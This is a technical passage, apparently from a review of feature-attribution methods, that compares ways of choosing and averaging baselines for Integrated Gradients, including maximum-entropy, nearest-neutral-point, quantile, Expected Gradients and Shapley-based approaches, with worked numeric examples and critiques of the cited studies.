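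A pixel-by-pixel mean recomputed from the shifted training images does move by m, and so does any baseline the user shifts by hand. The test is therefore a stronger objection to defining a baseline by a fixed number than to IG itself, because 0 represents a different image after the shift. Subtracting the mean colour before training is a shift of this kind, so a user who leaves the baseline at zero may get different maps from two models that differ only in their preprocessing.

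### Inputs along the path that are unlike any training data

The baseline also determines which intermediate images the network processes on the way to the input. With a black baseline, these are darker copies of the photograph, and with a noise baseline, they are the photograph covered by noise that gradually fades. With the maximum-distance baseline, the path starts at a negative, which loses contrast and then turns into the positive. If the picture has only pure black and white pixels, the image halfway along this path is a uniform grey.

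Blends of this kind usually lie outside the training data, because half of one photograph plus half of another is rarely a plausible photograph. They would all lie inside only if the set of training-like images were convex, meaning that it contained every point on the line between any two of its members. Sturmfels and colleagues consider that a strange assumption. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the problem with a diagram of a two-feature input space. The line from the zero baseline starts outside the region that contains the data, and training has not constrained the gradients there.

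The early part of the path from baseline to input often contributes most to the attribution, because the output tends to change quickly there before it levels off. With a black baseline, much of the attribution can therefore come from very dark images, which may not have appeared in the model's training data.

The model's behaviour there may also differ from its behaviour near the input. In an example adapted from Akhtar and Jalwana, the output is x₁ + 4x₂ + 1 when both features are at most 1, and 4x₁ + x₂ + 1 when both are above 1. The second formula applies at both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), so the first feature has four times the weight of the second at each input. From a baseline of (0, 0), IG attributes 3 to the first feature and 4.5 to the second at (1.5, 1.5), but 13 and 7 at (4, 4). The ranking changes because the second feature has the larger weight along two thirds of the path to (1.5,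 1.5) but only a quarter of the path to (4, 4).

Both results correctly describe the change from (0, 0), since the second feature does contribute more along the path to (1.5, 1.5). They would mislead someone who wanted to know which formula applies at the input. A baseline of (3, 3) lies in the same region as both inputs and gives an attribution ratio of 4 to 1 for each. But the model's output there is 16, so this baseline hardly represents absent features, and both attributions are negative for the smaller input.

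Choi and colleagues measured how steadily the model's confidence rises along the path, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if confidence never falls. For standard IG, the average ranged from 0.28 with EfficientNet-v2-small to 0.88 with a small Swin Transformer. Completeness holds even when confidence falls along part of the path, because rises and falls cancel in the total. The low values show that a blend closer to the photograph isn't always better evidence for the class, but they don't prove that the paths leave the training data.

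### How much the choice changes the results

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They replaced the top-ranked pixels with either the mean colour or blurred values and recorded how far the logit of the true class fell. Averages over many training images or many uniform noise images did better than most of the alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when the replacement pixels were also blurred, which suggests that a test can favour the baseline that resembles its replacement values. When they instead removed a box around the centre of each map, all the baselines did about the same, and only slightly better than random maps. They suspected this was because the objects were usually in the middle of the picture.

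The newer comparison in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* covers standard IG and two variants with curved paths, Guided IG and Spectral IG. Guided IG moves the features with the smallest gradients first, while Spectral IG splits the difference between input and baseline into components and adds the largest first, so coarse structure tends to appear before detail. The table gives their DiffID scores, where higher is better. DiffID is the score on the insertion test minus the score on the deletion test. Both tests feed the model altered images, and the subtraction is meant to cancel the distortion they share.

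| Method | Zero | Mean colour | Blurred copy | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Changing the baseline from zero to a blurred copy of the input nearly doubles the score of standard IG. Switching to Guided IG with a zero baseline helps less, raising the score from 0.156 to 0.254. A study that gives every method a zero baseline may therefore understate how well standard IG can perform.

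The best baseline in the table depends on the method, so the table doesn't show that blurring is best in general. Guided IG scores highest with the mean colour, and Spectral IG scores highest with zero, which is the worst choice for the other two methods. The results also come from one classifier, and differences as small as those in the Spectral IG row could easily change with another set of photographs.

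Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attributions in Path Methods* that their method, SAMP, was less sensitive to the choice of baseline. At each step, SAMP changes the pixels expected to change the output most. When they used images of zeros, images of ones, uniform noise and Gaussian noise as baselines, the contours in the maps hardly changed, but the overall brightness changed significantly.

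This comparison was visual, and it doesn't apply to standard IG. SAMP adds the attributions from two paths, one that removes the image and one that restores it, and the paths can have different baselines. A black pixel that gets no attribution on a path to black can therefore still get some on a path from white. The change in brightness also matters to anyone who uses the attributions as amounts, not just to locate the object.

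## Optimising a single baseline for maximum uncertainty

The standard baselines take no account of the model, so it is a matter of luck whether the model's prediction for them is neutral. Tan's maximum-entropy baseline starts from the model instead. It is an input at which the predictive entropy H is as high as possible:

x′ = argmaxₓ H(softmax(z(x)))

Here z(x) is the list of logits for an input x, and argmax means the x that gives the largest value. The formula doesn't include the photograph being explained, so one search per model gives a baseline for all its predictions. The objective also doesn't favour copying the photograph's outline, whereas the blurred and maximum-distance baselines do copy it.

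### How the search works

Training adjusts a network's weights while the images stay fixed. Here the weights stay fixed and the search adjusts the image, by gradient ascent. It starts from some image, computes the predictive entropy and uses backpropagation to find how the entropy would change with each pixel. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the entropy, and repeats:

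x ← clip(x + η ∂H/∂x)

The step size is η. Clipping sets any value outside the valid range to the nearest end of that range. The user can check the optimised baseline by comparing the entropy of the model's predicted class probabilities with the maximum for C classes, log C, which is 2.303 for ten digit classes.

The search can stall well short of this maximum. For a model with two classes, let z be the log-odds of the first class and p its probability. The entropy then changes with z at the rate

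dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

At z = 2 the rate is −0.21, but at z = 10 it is −0.0005, because p is almost exactly 1. An image that the model classifies with near certainty is therefore a poor starting point for the optimisation.

Tan tests two versions of the baseline. The uniform-value version gives every pixel the same value, so scanning the valid range is enough to find the value with the highest entropy. Making ten probabilities equal means meeting nine separate conditions, which is rarely possible by adjusting one number. The free-pixel version lets every pixel vary separately and can usually get much closer to equal probabilities. But an MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so an enormous number of images typically meet all nine conditions and have maximum entropy.

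### Toy data and digits

Tan first tested the idea on small artificial data tables with known explanations. In each table, k of the f features jointly determine which of c classes a row belongs to, so the correct explanation gives those k features an attribution of 1 and the others 0. A two-layer network learned the classes with 100% accuracy. Tan then ran IG with 100 steps from every uniform baseline in the valid range and measured the attributions' error against the correct explanation. The error was smallest close to the baseline with the highest entropy.

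Another possible explanation for this agreement is that the baseline never matches the input. The features in the examples are 0 or 1, so a row of zeros and a row of ones are both real inputs, which the network classifies correctly and probably confidently. The entropy peak must then lie between them, where a baseline differs from every feature of every input, so no relevant feature loses its attribution because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. In the main results, Tan explains a row of zeros, for which a zero baseline gives every feature an attribution of exactly zero. The toy data can't separate the benefit of avoiding such matches from the benefit of high entropy.

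The correct attributions for MNIST digits are unknown, so Tan approximated them with a weighted vote of 17 explanation methods, giving more weight to those that did well on a simple pixel-removal test. For 100 test images per network, Tan then searched for the uniform baseline whose IG map had the highest rank correlation with the vote. The best baselines clustered near the entropy peak on both a fully connected network and a convolutional network (CNN). Both peaks were close to zero, which may be why zero often works as a baseline.

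To rule out a general preference for values around zero, Tan added two networks with entropy peaks far from zero. The best baselines moved towards the new peaks but didn't coincide with them. One network was the fully connected one with shifted inputs and a compensating first layer. As the input-shift test showed, IG gives the same attributions for such a network when the baseline shifts too, so some movement was inevitable. The other network, a more complex CNN, is better evidence. The vote is a weak standard because it includes IG and a smoothed version of IG, and 17 methods that rely on similar gradients can share the same mistake.

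### The ablation test

Tan also used the entropy version of the deletion test to compare the baselines, replacing pixels with positive attributions. The table gives the mean scores for 10,000 MNIST digits and 1,000 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Higher scores are better.

| Baseline for IG | Fully connected, MNIST | CNN, MNIST | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
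| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Blurred copy | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Maximum distance | 0.131 | 0.382 | 0.379 |
| Uniform noise | 0.210 | 0.471 | 0.447 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum entropy, uniform value | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, free pixels | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |
| Random map, no IG | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |

The free-pixel baseline clearly performs best on the fully connected network. On the CNN it does worse than the zero baseline, and the uniform-value version performs best. Given the variances that Tan reports, the standard error of each MNIST mean is about 0.003, so neither result is likely to be due to the particular digits in the test set. On CIFAR-10 the standard error is about 0.01, which is larger than the gap between the free-pixel baseline and either noise baseline. A random map scores 0.322 there, so the baselines can differ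 only within a narrow margin.

A second table for the CNN gives lower scores for the same baselines, with 0.379 for zero and 0.342 for free pixels. Tan doesn't explain the difference, but the zero baseline scores higher than the free-pixel baseline in both tables.

The test may also favour the maximum-entropy baseline, because Tan takes the replacement pixels from it. Tan chose these pixels because no other image has higher entropy. But with this baseline, IG attributes the effect of changing the baseline's pixels to the input's, and the test changes pixels from the input's values back to the baseline's.

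For the linear logit x₁ + x₂ and the input (0.9, 0.5), IG with a baseline of (0.8, 0) attributes 0.1 to the first feature and 0.5 to the second. With a zero baseline it attributes 0.9 and 0.5, which reverses the ranking. If the test removes features by replacing them with their values in (0.8, 0), removing the first lowers the logit by 0.1 and removing the second lowers it by 0.5. These drops match the attributions from the (0.8, 0) baseline exactly, while the zero baseline ranks the features in the wrong order. If the test replaces features with zeros instead, the drops match the attributions from the zero baseline exactly.

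Despite this advantage, the free-pixel baseline didn't come first on the CNN or on CIFAR-10. Its lead on the fully connected network still needs to be confirmed with other replacement values. Even there, the choice of method matters more than the baseline. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation scored 1.283, four times the best score for IG, though on the CNN it scored below IG with a baseline of zeros.

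### A linear classifier with many neutral inputs

A small made-up model shows how little maximum entropy settles. It has two features, a and b, and two classes, and the log-odds of the first class are

z = 2a + b − 1

For the input (1, 1), z is 2 and the probability of the first class is 88%. The model is linear, so IG gives each feature its weight times its difference from the baseline. From the zero baseline, where z = −1, the attributions are 2 for a and 1 for b.

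Entropy is highest where z = 0, which is true along the whole line b = 1 − 2a. The baselines (0.5, 0), (0.4, 0.2) and (3, −5) all lie on it, and the model gives each class exactly 50% at all three. For the same input, (1, 1), they give these attributions:

| Maximum-entropy baseline | Attribution of a | Attribution of b |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.2) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| (3, −5) | −4 | 6 |

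Each pair adds up to 2, as completeness requires. Moving along the line produces every pair of numbers with that sum, so maximum entropy determines the total but not how it is split.

Gradient ascent doesn't resolve this, because its result depends on where it starts. In this model it moves only in the direction of the weights, (2, 1), or directly against it. From (0, 0) it ends at (0.4, 0.2), and from (0.9, 0.2) it ends at (0.5, 0). From (3, −5) it doesn't move, because the entropy there is already at its maximum.

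The baseline (3, −5) also carries a lot of information. Its value of a adds 6 to the log-odds and its value of b subtracts 5, so the even prediction comes from strong evidence on both sides. If both features must lie between 0 and 1, clipping to that range excludes this point and limits b's attribution to at most half of the total.

Restricting the baseline to the valid input range doesn't always prevent opposing evidence from cancelling. In the model z = 4a − 4b, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both valid and both have maximum entropy, but at (1, 1) this is because evidence of 4 in each direction cancels. For the input (1, 0), a baseline of (0, 0) attributes everything to a, while (1, 1) attributes everything to b. Similarly, an image that is half elephant and half microscope could produce an even split between those two classes.

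So the search needs a further rule for choosing among neutral inputs. The next table shows the results of applying four such rules to the first model, again for the input (1, 1). Where a rule uses the data, a and b are taken to be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Baseline | Probability | Attribution of a | Attribution of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral point nearest this input | (0.2, 0.6) | 50% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
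| Neutral point nearest the data mean | (0.3, 0.4) | 50% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Neutral point with equal quantiles | (0.33, 0.33) | 50% | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Smallest low-order effects | (0.5, 0.5) | 62% | 1 | 0.5 |

### Staying close to the input

One remedy is to penalise distance from the input. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, did this in a study that used IG to measure the influence of concepts such as "striped" on a classifier. They worked with a hidden layer's activations, but the same objective can be written for pixels. For an input x, they print it as

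x′ = argminᵤ ‖x − u‖ + λH(u)

where u is a candidate baseline, ‖x − u‖ is its distance from the input and λ is a large number. The sign of the entropy term is wrong. Minimising this sum also minimises the entropy, so with a large λ it would lead to a baseline that the model classifies with near certainty. The term should be −λH(u). This seems to be only a misprint, since their derivation places the baseline at a probability of 0.5 and their measured maximum-entropy baselines have an average probability of 50%.

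With the sign corrected, λ has to be large because entropy is nearly flat around its peak. In the linear example, with λ = 100, the search stops at a log-odds of about 0.02, or a probability of 50.4%. With a very small λ, the baseline would stay at the input.

As λ grows, the baseline approaches the nearest neutral point. For a linear model with weights w and log-odds z, that point is x − zw/‖w‖², which gives attributions of

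IGᵢ = z wᵢ² / ‖w‖²

This formula depends on the input only through z. In the example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0.5, 1) both have z = 1, so both get attributions of 0.8 for a and 0.2 for b, although b is absent from the first and at its maximum in the second. Schrouff and colleagues derive a similar formula for the last layer of a two-class model, where each concept's score is a fixed multiple of the difference between the predicted probability and 0.5. Their formula is convenient because it needs no integral, but it ranks the concepts the same way for every input.

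Their measurements show why a model-based check is useful. A network trained to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones was given several supposedly empty images. It assigned "vertical" a probability of 62% for a black image and 100% for a white one. For Gaussian noise, the average was 60%, fairly close to 50%, but individual draws scored close to 0% or 100%, so the standard deviation was 41 percentage points. The maximum-entropy baselines stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of 50%.

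However, choosing a baseline with a neutral output didn't reliably improve the explanations. Schrouff and colleagues measured how well the concept scores distinguished a network that used a concept from one that didn't. They compared the maximum-entropy and black baselines for two concepts in three layers, and each baseline had the better median score in three of the six comparisons.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci et al., 2025) also chooses the nearest neutral point, but requires it to lie within the data distribution. The search handles two classes and uses no gradients. From a starting sample, it moves towards a randomly chosen training sample of the class that the model currently considers less likely. The step size is proportional to the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, so the steps shrink near the decision boundary,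 where the classes are equally likely. Many runs produce many boundary points, and the user takes the one closest to the input as the baseline.

Morasso and colleagues prefer the closest point because the path from a distant one may cross the boundary several times, adding up gradients from unrelated parts of the model. The path from the closest point avoids this because any other crossing would be even closer to the input. On four synthetic datasets, including simulated brain images with 53 informative pixels out of 5,290, the search found boundary points that agreed well with those from established methods. In the examples they show, the chosen baselines gave only positive attributions, while distant ones gave both positive and negative ones.

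They treat the positive signs as evidence of quality, but in a linear model the signs are positive because the formula squares the weights. Suppose z = 2a − b and the input is (1, 1). The nearest neutral point, which serves as the baseline, is (0.6, 1.2), and the attributions are 0.8 and 0.2. Feature b gets a positive attribution even though raising it lowers the score, because its input value is below its baseline value. Morasso and colleagues therefore recommend reading the average gradient and the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ separately. For b, these are −1 and −0.2, which are more informative than their product.

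The nearest point also depends on the units. If a in the first model is measured on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, its weight falls from 2 to 0.2, and the attributions for the same case change from 1.6 and 0.4 to about 0.08 and 1.92. Converting a fixed baseline to the new units would leave its attributions unchanged. Pixels share a scale, so this is mainly a problem for tables that mix columns such as age and income.

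### Staying close to the data

Hentschel measures distance from the average of the data instead of the input:

x′ = argminᵤ ‖u − E[X]‖² subject to f(u) = f₀

Here E[X] is the average input and f₀ is the neutral prediction, which can be Hentschel's or equal probabilities. The search produces one baseline for the whole model, so the attributions again depend on the features of each input.

In Hentschel's regression, (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, the neutral point nearest the average input is about (−0.37, 0.13). Using it as the baseline for the input (3, 0) gives attributions of 2.13 and −0.13. The neutral points (0, 1) and (1, 2) also give attributions that total 2, but each of the three baselines splits that total differently.

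The rule makes the choice reproducible, and Hentschel recommends it when an audit or a regulatory record has to show one reference. But a point close to the average can still lie in a gap between groups of real data, and the path from it to the input may cross regions absent from the model's training data. Hentschel therefore treats the rule as an exception and normally averages over many neutral inputs. The distance still depends on the units of the features.

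### Equal quantiles

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, avoid the problem with units by using quantiles. Their neutral prediction is the threshold at which a decision changes. If a bank rejects applicants whose risk of default is above 20%, the neutral prediction is 20%, whatever the average risk. To choose among the inputs with this output, they treat all the features alike.

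In a one-layer model, the baseline sets every feature that raises the output to the same quantile p of its own distribution, and every feature that lowers the output to quantile 1 − p. As p rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from its lowest value to its highest, so it must equal the threshold at some p. In the example with a and b, that p is 1/3. Changing the units of a scales its quantiles by the same factor, so the attributions stay the same.

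Each feature's quantile is chosen separately, which can produce impossible combinations. For example, if age raises a score and years of work experience lower it, a baseline at p = 0.1 describes someone who is younger than 90% of the applicants but has more experience than 90% of them.

For deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues treat every unit as a separate one-layer model and work backwards from the output. The number of baselines required is the product of the layer widths, so a network with three hidden layers of 100 units and one output requires a million baselines.

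They tested the method with Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every possible order of switching features from their baseline values to their real values. As they removed features, only the neutral baseline brought the log-odds steadily to zero on both synthetic and credit-card data. It was guaranteed to end at zero, because removing every feature leaves the neutral baseline and they had set the threshold to 50%.

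A fairer comparison replaced the top-ranked features with their average values, which don't depend on the baseline, and retrained the network. The neutral baseline did best on the credit-card data, but averaging over baselines drawn from the dataset did better on the synthetic data.

### Penalising spurious interactions

In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) consider a baseline value correct if switching a feature to it removes every interaction that involves the feature and creates no new ones. They learn baseline values using this criterion rather than aiming for a neutral prediction. For example, a bird classifier may respond to a forehead, eyes and beak only when all three are present. If the baseline blurs the forehead but the classifier still partly detects it, part of this joint effect remains and looks like a separate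 effect of the eyes and beak.

Their example with numbers is f = (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at the input (3, 4), leaving out a constant factor. From the baseline (2, 3), the output of 1 comes from a single interaction between the two features, and each feature gets 1/2. From the baseline (1, 1), the same function breaks up into four effects:

- a constant of 2
- −4 for x₁ alone
- −3 for x₂ alone
- 6 for the pair

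The first feature now gets −4 + 6/2 = −1 and the second gets −3 + 6/2 = 0. These are Shapley values, but IG gives the same results for this function. The wrong baseline has turned one interaction into several smaller effects, which changes the explanation.

Ren and colleagues therefore search for the baseline values that minimise the total size, over many inputs, of low-order effects, which involve few features. The exact sum has exponentially many terms, so in practice they penalise how much the output changes when a feature is added while only a few others are present.

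They tested this on 100 random functions with known baseline values of 0 or 1, and recovered 98% to 99% of the values. The standard was lenient, because any answer within 0.5 of the truth counted as correct. On another set of artificial functions, their baselines gave correct Shapley values for 100% of features, compared with 83% for zero baselines and 73% for mean baselines.

The evidence from images is more limited. On 20 MNIST digits and 20 CIFAR-10 photographs, masking with the learned values left fewer old and new interactions than masking with zeros, means or blur. But the number of these interactions is close to the quantity that the method minimises.

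The results also don't show that the learned baseline is neutral. The linear classifier has no interactions, so the practical penalty reduces to the sum of |wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)| over the data. This sum is smallest when each baseline feature is at its median, (0.5, 0.5), where the model gives the first class a probability of 62%. Someone who needs a neutral baseline would have to add neutrality as a condition.

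### Optimised inputs that look like noise

The free-pixel search need not produce an image that looks like a photograph, because its objective doesn't require neighbouring pixels to be similar. It can also leave unchanged any feature of the starting image that doesn't affect the entropy. The search may therefore end with noise if it starts from noise, or with a barely altered copy if it starts from a photograph.

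Penalising distance from the input makes the second outcome more likely. Suppose a linear classifier for colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 weights, all either 0.01 or −0.01, and gives a photograph log-odds of 5. To reach the nearest neutral point, each colour value has to move by only 0.0033 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image. The baseline would look identical to the photograph, and every colour value would get the same attribution because all the squared weights are equal.

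Real image classifiers aren't linear, but adversarial examples show that tiny changes can have large effects on them too. Schrouff and colleagues similarly could make an image that looked identical to the original and left the model's prediction unchanged, but flipped the concept reading at the hidden layer.

Clipping to the valid range doesn't prevent such patterns, because they change pixel values by far too little to reach the limits of the range. Keeping the baseline near the data mean doesn't prevent them either, though it does mean the pattern is hidden in an average image instead of a copy of the photograph. If that average is a plain grey, the optimised baseline also shares the mean baseline's problem with grey pixels.

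Other restrictions work better, but each has a drawback. A uniform value excludes all texture but may not reach maximum entropy. A penalty on fine detail, like the one in FRInGe, still allows smooth variation between pixels. The search by Morasso and colleagues can only blend its starting point with training samples, so it cannot directly add adversarial texture. But blends of photographs can be unlike any real photograph, and the nearest blend it finds may be far from the nearest neutral input.

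Ren and colleagues tested whether their penalty on interactions would remove an adversarial perturbation. They started the search at an adversarial image and measured the distance to the original image before and after. For MNIST digits with the LeNet network, the distance fell from 2.33 to 0.43. For CIFAR-10 photographs with ResNet-20, it fell only from 1.19 to 1.11, so most of the perturbation may have remained. Even a perfect recovery would not give a baseline without information, because the original image still contains the object.

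## Averaging over many baselines

When many inputs are equally neutral, the attributions depend on which one is chosen as the baseline. Several methods avoid this choice by running IG from many baselines and averaging the attributions. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* recommends averaging for random-noise baselines, because each draw hides different pixels. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) argues more generally that using many baselines makes any one of them less likely to dominate the result.

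Averaging over baselines helps with the two-pixel detector F(x₁, x₂) = x₂(1 − x₁). For the input (0, 1), Integrated Gradients gives all the attribution to the white pixel with a black baseline and to the black pixel with a white baseline. Averaging the two results gives each pixel 0.5, which is reasonable because the output depends on both.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* asks why we should average over black and white baselines rather than red and green ones. It proposes a reference distribution, which gives every possible baseline a probability, so an unknown pixel has a range of plausible values instead of one fixed value. The article also asks whether this only postpones the problem, since the user now has to choose a distribution. To some extent it does, and the methods below differ mainly in that choice.

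### What the averaged attributions add up to

For a reference distribution Q, the averaged attribution of feature i is

Aᵢ(x) = E[IGᵢ(x, x′)], with x′ drawn from Q

where IGᵢ(x, x′) is the IG attribution from the baseline x′. For each baseline, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). Averaging leaves F(x) as it is and replaces F(x′) with its mean:

Σᵢ Aᵢ(x) = F(x) − E[F(x′)]

So completeness still holds, but relative to the average output over the baselines. Ordinary IG is the special case in which Q puts all its probability on a single baseline.

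The average output can be neutral even if no single baseline's output is. If half the baselines have log-odds of +5 and the other half −5, the average is 0, which corresponds to equal probabilities, even though the model gives one class a probability above 99% for every baseline.

Averaging the attributions also differs from averaging the baselines first. In the detector example, the average of black and white is mid-grey, and a mid-grey baseline gives each pixel 0.375, not 0.5. The two procedures agree for a linear model, where

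Aᵢ(x) = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[x′ᵢ])

This formula shows a problem with Gaussian noise centred on the input, which the Taylor paper describes as a common reference distribution. The noisy copies average out to the input, so every attribution in a linear model is zero. In a nonlinear model, the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the original input and the average output for its noisy copies. This doesn't explain the prediction relative to an absence of information, though it may be worth knowing.

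### Expected Gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, use the training data as the reference distribution. Running IG in full from every training example would be very slow, so their method, Expected Gradients, samples the baseline and the position on the path together:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

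Here x′ is a random training input and α is a random number between 0 and 1. Each draw takes one gradient, and the attribution is the average over the draws. By comparison, running IG with 50 steps from each of 100 baselines takes 5,000 gradients.

A single draw is very noisy. For F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with 0 as the only baseline, a draw gives 2 if α is below 1/2 and 0 if it is above. The correct attribution is the expected value, 1, and the average of 100 draws still has a standard error of 0.1. Completeness therefore holds exactly in expectation but only approximately for a finite sample.

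Using one point per baseline is still a good use of a fixed budget. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) explains that feature i always changes at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ on a straight path, so this rate doesn't need to be estimated. The paper's own method uses curved paths, where it must estimate the rate, so it benefits more from extra points on each path than from extra baselines.

Erion and colleagues needed a method that needed little compute because they used attributions during training. They add a penalty to the training loss, such as one for large differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. One draw per training example was enough, since the errors average out over many steps. For attribution maps of trained models, they used 100 draws.

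Erion and colleagues also compared attribution methods directly, on synthetic data with correlated features. They used 18 scores, which differ in whether the top-ranked features are kept or removed and in how the missing ones are filled in. Expected Gradients beat IG on 17 of the 18, but mostly by small margins. A typical pair of scores is 3.731 against 3.667, while plain gradients scored 0.096. The largest relative gap was 0.880 against 0.822. They report a p-value of 0.00007, which is the chance of getting at least 17 heads in 18 fair coin tosses. But the scores come from the same kind of data and overlap heavily in what they measure, so they are not independent, and the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

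Expected Gradients averages over baselines that carry information, since every baseline for an image classifier is a photograph of something. A photograph of an elephant is compared with one of a microscope, then one of a goldfinch, and so on. The outlines of these objects fade from the averaged attribution map only because they differ from draw to draw. Some baselines show the same class as the input. With two equally common classes, half of them do, and the attributions for each of these baselines add up to roughly zero, which lowers the total attribution after averaging.

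The user can also draw the baselines from only part of the data. For example, Martino and Tschiatschek mention work in particle physics that averages over background events.

### Baselines that contain part of the input

Other methods build their baselines from the input. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) starts with one baseline, such as a black image, and samples further baselines from the straight line between it and the input. The paper proves that averaging over them is equivalent to a single integral along that line, with each point weighted by the probability that a sampled baseline lies before it. The weight therefore rises towards the input, where a saturated model has its smallest gradients.

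For example, in the one-variable network with an input of 2, a first baseline of 0 and uniform sampling, half the sampled baselines lie on the plateau above 1 and give an attribution of 0. The others give between 0 and 1. The average over all the baselines is 0.25, although raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. Averaging over partial copies of the input therefore brings back some of the saturation problem that IG was meant to solve.

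Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink Baseline of Integrated Gradients from the Perspective of Shapley Value*, mix the input with a default baseline feature by feature. Their method, Shapley Integrated Gradients, is based on coalitions, which are sets of features that count as present. The baseline for a coalition has the input's values for the features in the coalition and default values, such as zeros, for the rest. The Shapley value of a feature is a weighted average of the change in output when that feature joins each coalition of the others. For N features, a coalition of k features has the weight

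w(k) = k!(N − k − 1)!/N!

There are more coalitions of middling size than of extreme size, but each has a smaller weight, so every size from 0 to N − 1 has the same total weight, 1/N. Sampling coalitions according to their weights therefore means picking a size uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size. The paper's proof assumes this procedure, but the printed algorithm draws sizes in proportion to w(k), the weight of one coalition of size k, which strongly favours the smallest and largest sizes. With 12 features, about 89% of the baselines would contain either none of the input's features or all but one.

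Even with the right sampling, Shapley Integrated Gradients does not give Shapley values. For F = x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), with defaults of zero, the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5, while IG from (0, 0) gives 0.667 and 0.333. Shapley Integrated Gradients uses the baseline (0, 0) half the time and (1, 0) and (0, 1) a quarter of the time each, which gives 0.583 and 0.417, halfway between the Shapley and IG values. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that IG from a coalition only approximates a feature's marginal contribution.

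A test of the method used GridWorld, a toy maze in which an agent earns rewards for its moves. Each pair of a position and an action was a feature, which gave 12 features in the smaller maze and 20 in the larger. The true Shapley values were known. In all four settings, over ten runs, the new method ranked the features closer to their true order than random, zero or mean baselines did.

The results on images were weaker. On 500 ImageNet photographs, removing the top-ranked pixels changed the predictions about as much as it did with zero or mean baselines. Liu and colleagues also compared maps of faces by eye and preferred their own, but the dataset is private and too small for measurements. In the face test, they treated each block of 80 × 80 pixels as a single feature, which they describe as slightly coarse.

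These baselines contain parts of the input by design, and a feature gets zero attribution whenever it belongs to the coalition. They make sense for approximating Shapley values, but not for reducing the information a baseline carries.

### Weighting baselines by a deletion test

Expected Gradients gives all sampled baselines the same weight. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, argue that some baselines suit a given photograph better than others and should count for more. For each baseline, they run IG and remove pixels in order of attribution until the class score falls to half its original value. If this takes D pixels, the baseline's weight is proportional to 1/D, so a baseline that takes 1,000 pixels gets three times the weight of one that takes 3,000.

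A binary search finds D without trying every number of pixels. The search as printed removes more pixels when the score has already fallen too far, which is backwards and presumably a misprint.

The experiments use six baselines per photograph: black, white, the photograph's median colour, the average colour of its four corners and two noise images. None is a training photograph, so "Expected Gradients" here means weighting these six images equally. The table shows three of the seven classifiers. Lower deletion scores are better. The overlap score measures how well the top-ranked pixels fall inside a hand-drawn outline of the object, and higher is better.

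| Classifier | Deletion, equal weights | Deletion, weighted | Overlap, equal weights | Overlap, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.084 | 0.064 | 0.418 | 0.462 |
| ResNet101 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.391 | 0.463 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.132 | 0.106 | 0.387 | 0.409 |

Across all seven, weighting improved the deletion score by 19% to 36%. This was expected, because baselines that do well on a deletion test get larger weights. The overlap score, a more independent check, improved by 6% to 19%. But overlap with the object doesn't measure importance to the model, which may well rely on the background.

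Tran and colleagues say their method trades extra computation for better maps, since finding D takes additional runs of the model for each baseline. The method also has a less visible drawback. The attributions add up to F(x) minus the weighted average output of the baselines, and the weights change from one photograph to the next, so two photographs with the same score can have different totals. The rule also doesn't favour baselines that have a neutral prediction or that lack content from the input.

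### Averaging over neutral inputs

Hentschel chooses baselines by neutrality. The neutral prediction f₀ is the average outcome, or the class frequencies for a classifier. The inputs for which f(x) = f₀ form the neutral set, which is usually a curve or surface rather than a single point. Canonical Integrated Gradients averages IG over baselines drawn from the data distribution restricted to this set, so common neutral inputs count more than rare ones.

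In a finite dataset with continuous outputs, probably no input has a prediction of exactly f₀. The method therefore gives more weight to training inputs the closer their predictions are to it. If rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − f₀ is the gap for training input i, its preliminary weight is

qᵢ ∝ exp(−½(rᵢ/τ)²)

scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The bandwidth τ determines how quickly the weight falls as the gap grows. The distance is measured between predictions, so two neutral inputs can be very different from each other and still both have high weights.

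The weighted average of the predictions will usually miss f₀ slightly. A second step changes the weights as little as possible to remove the error:

wᵢ = qᵢ(1 − μ(rᵢ − μ)/σ²)

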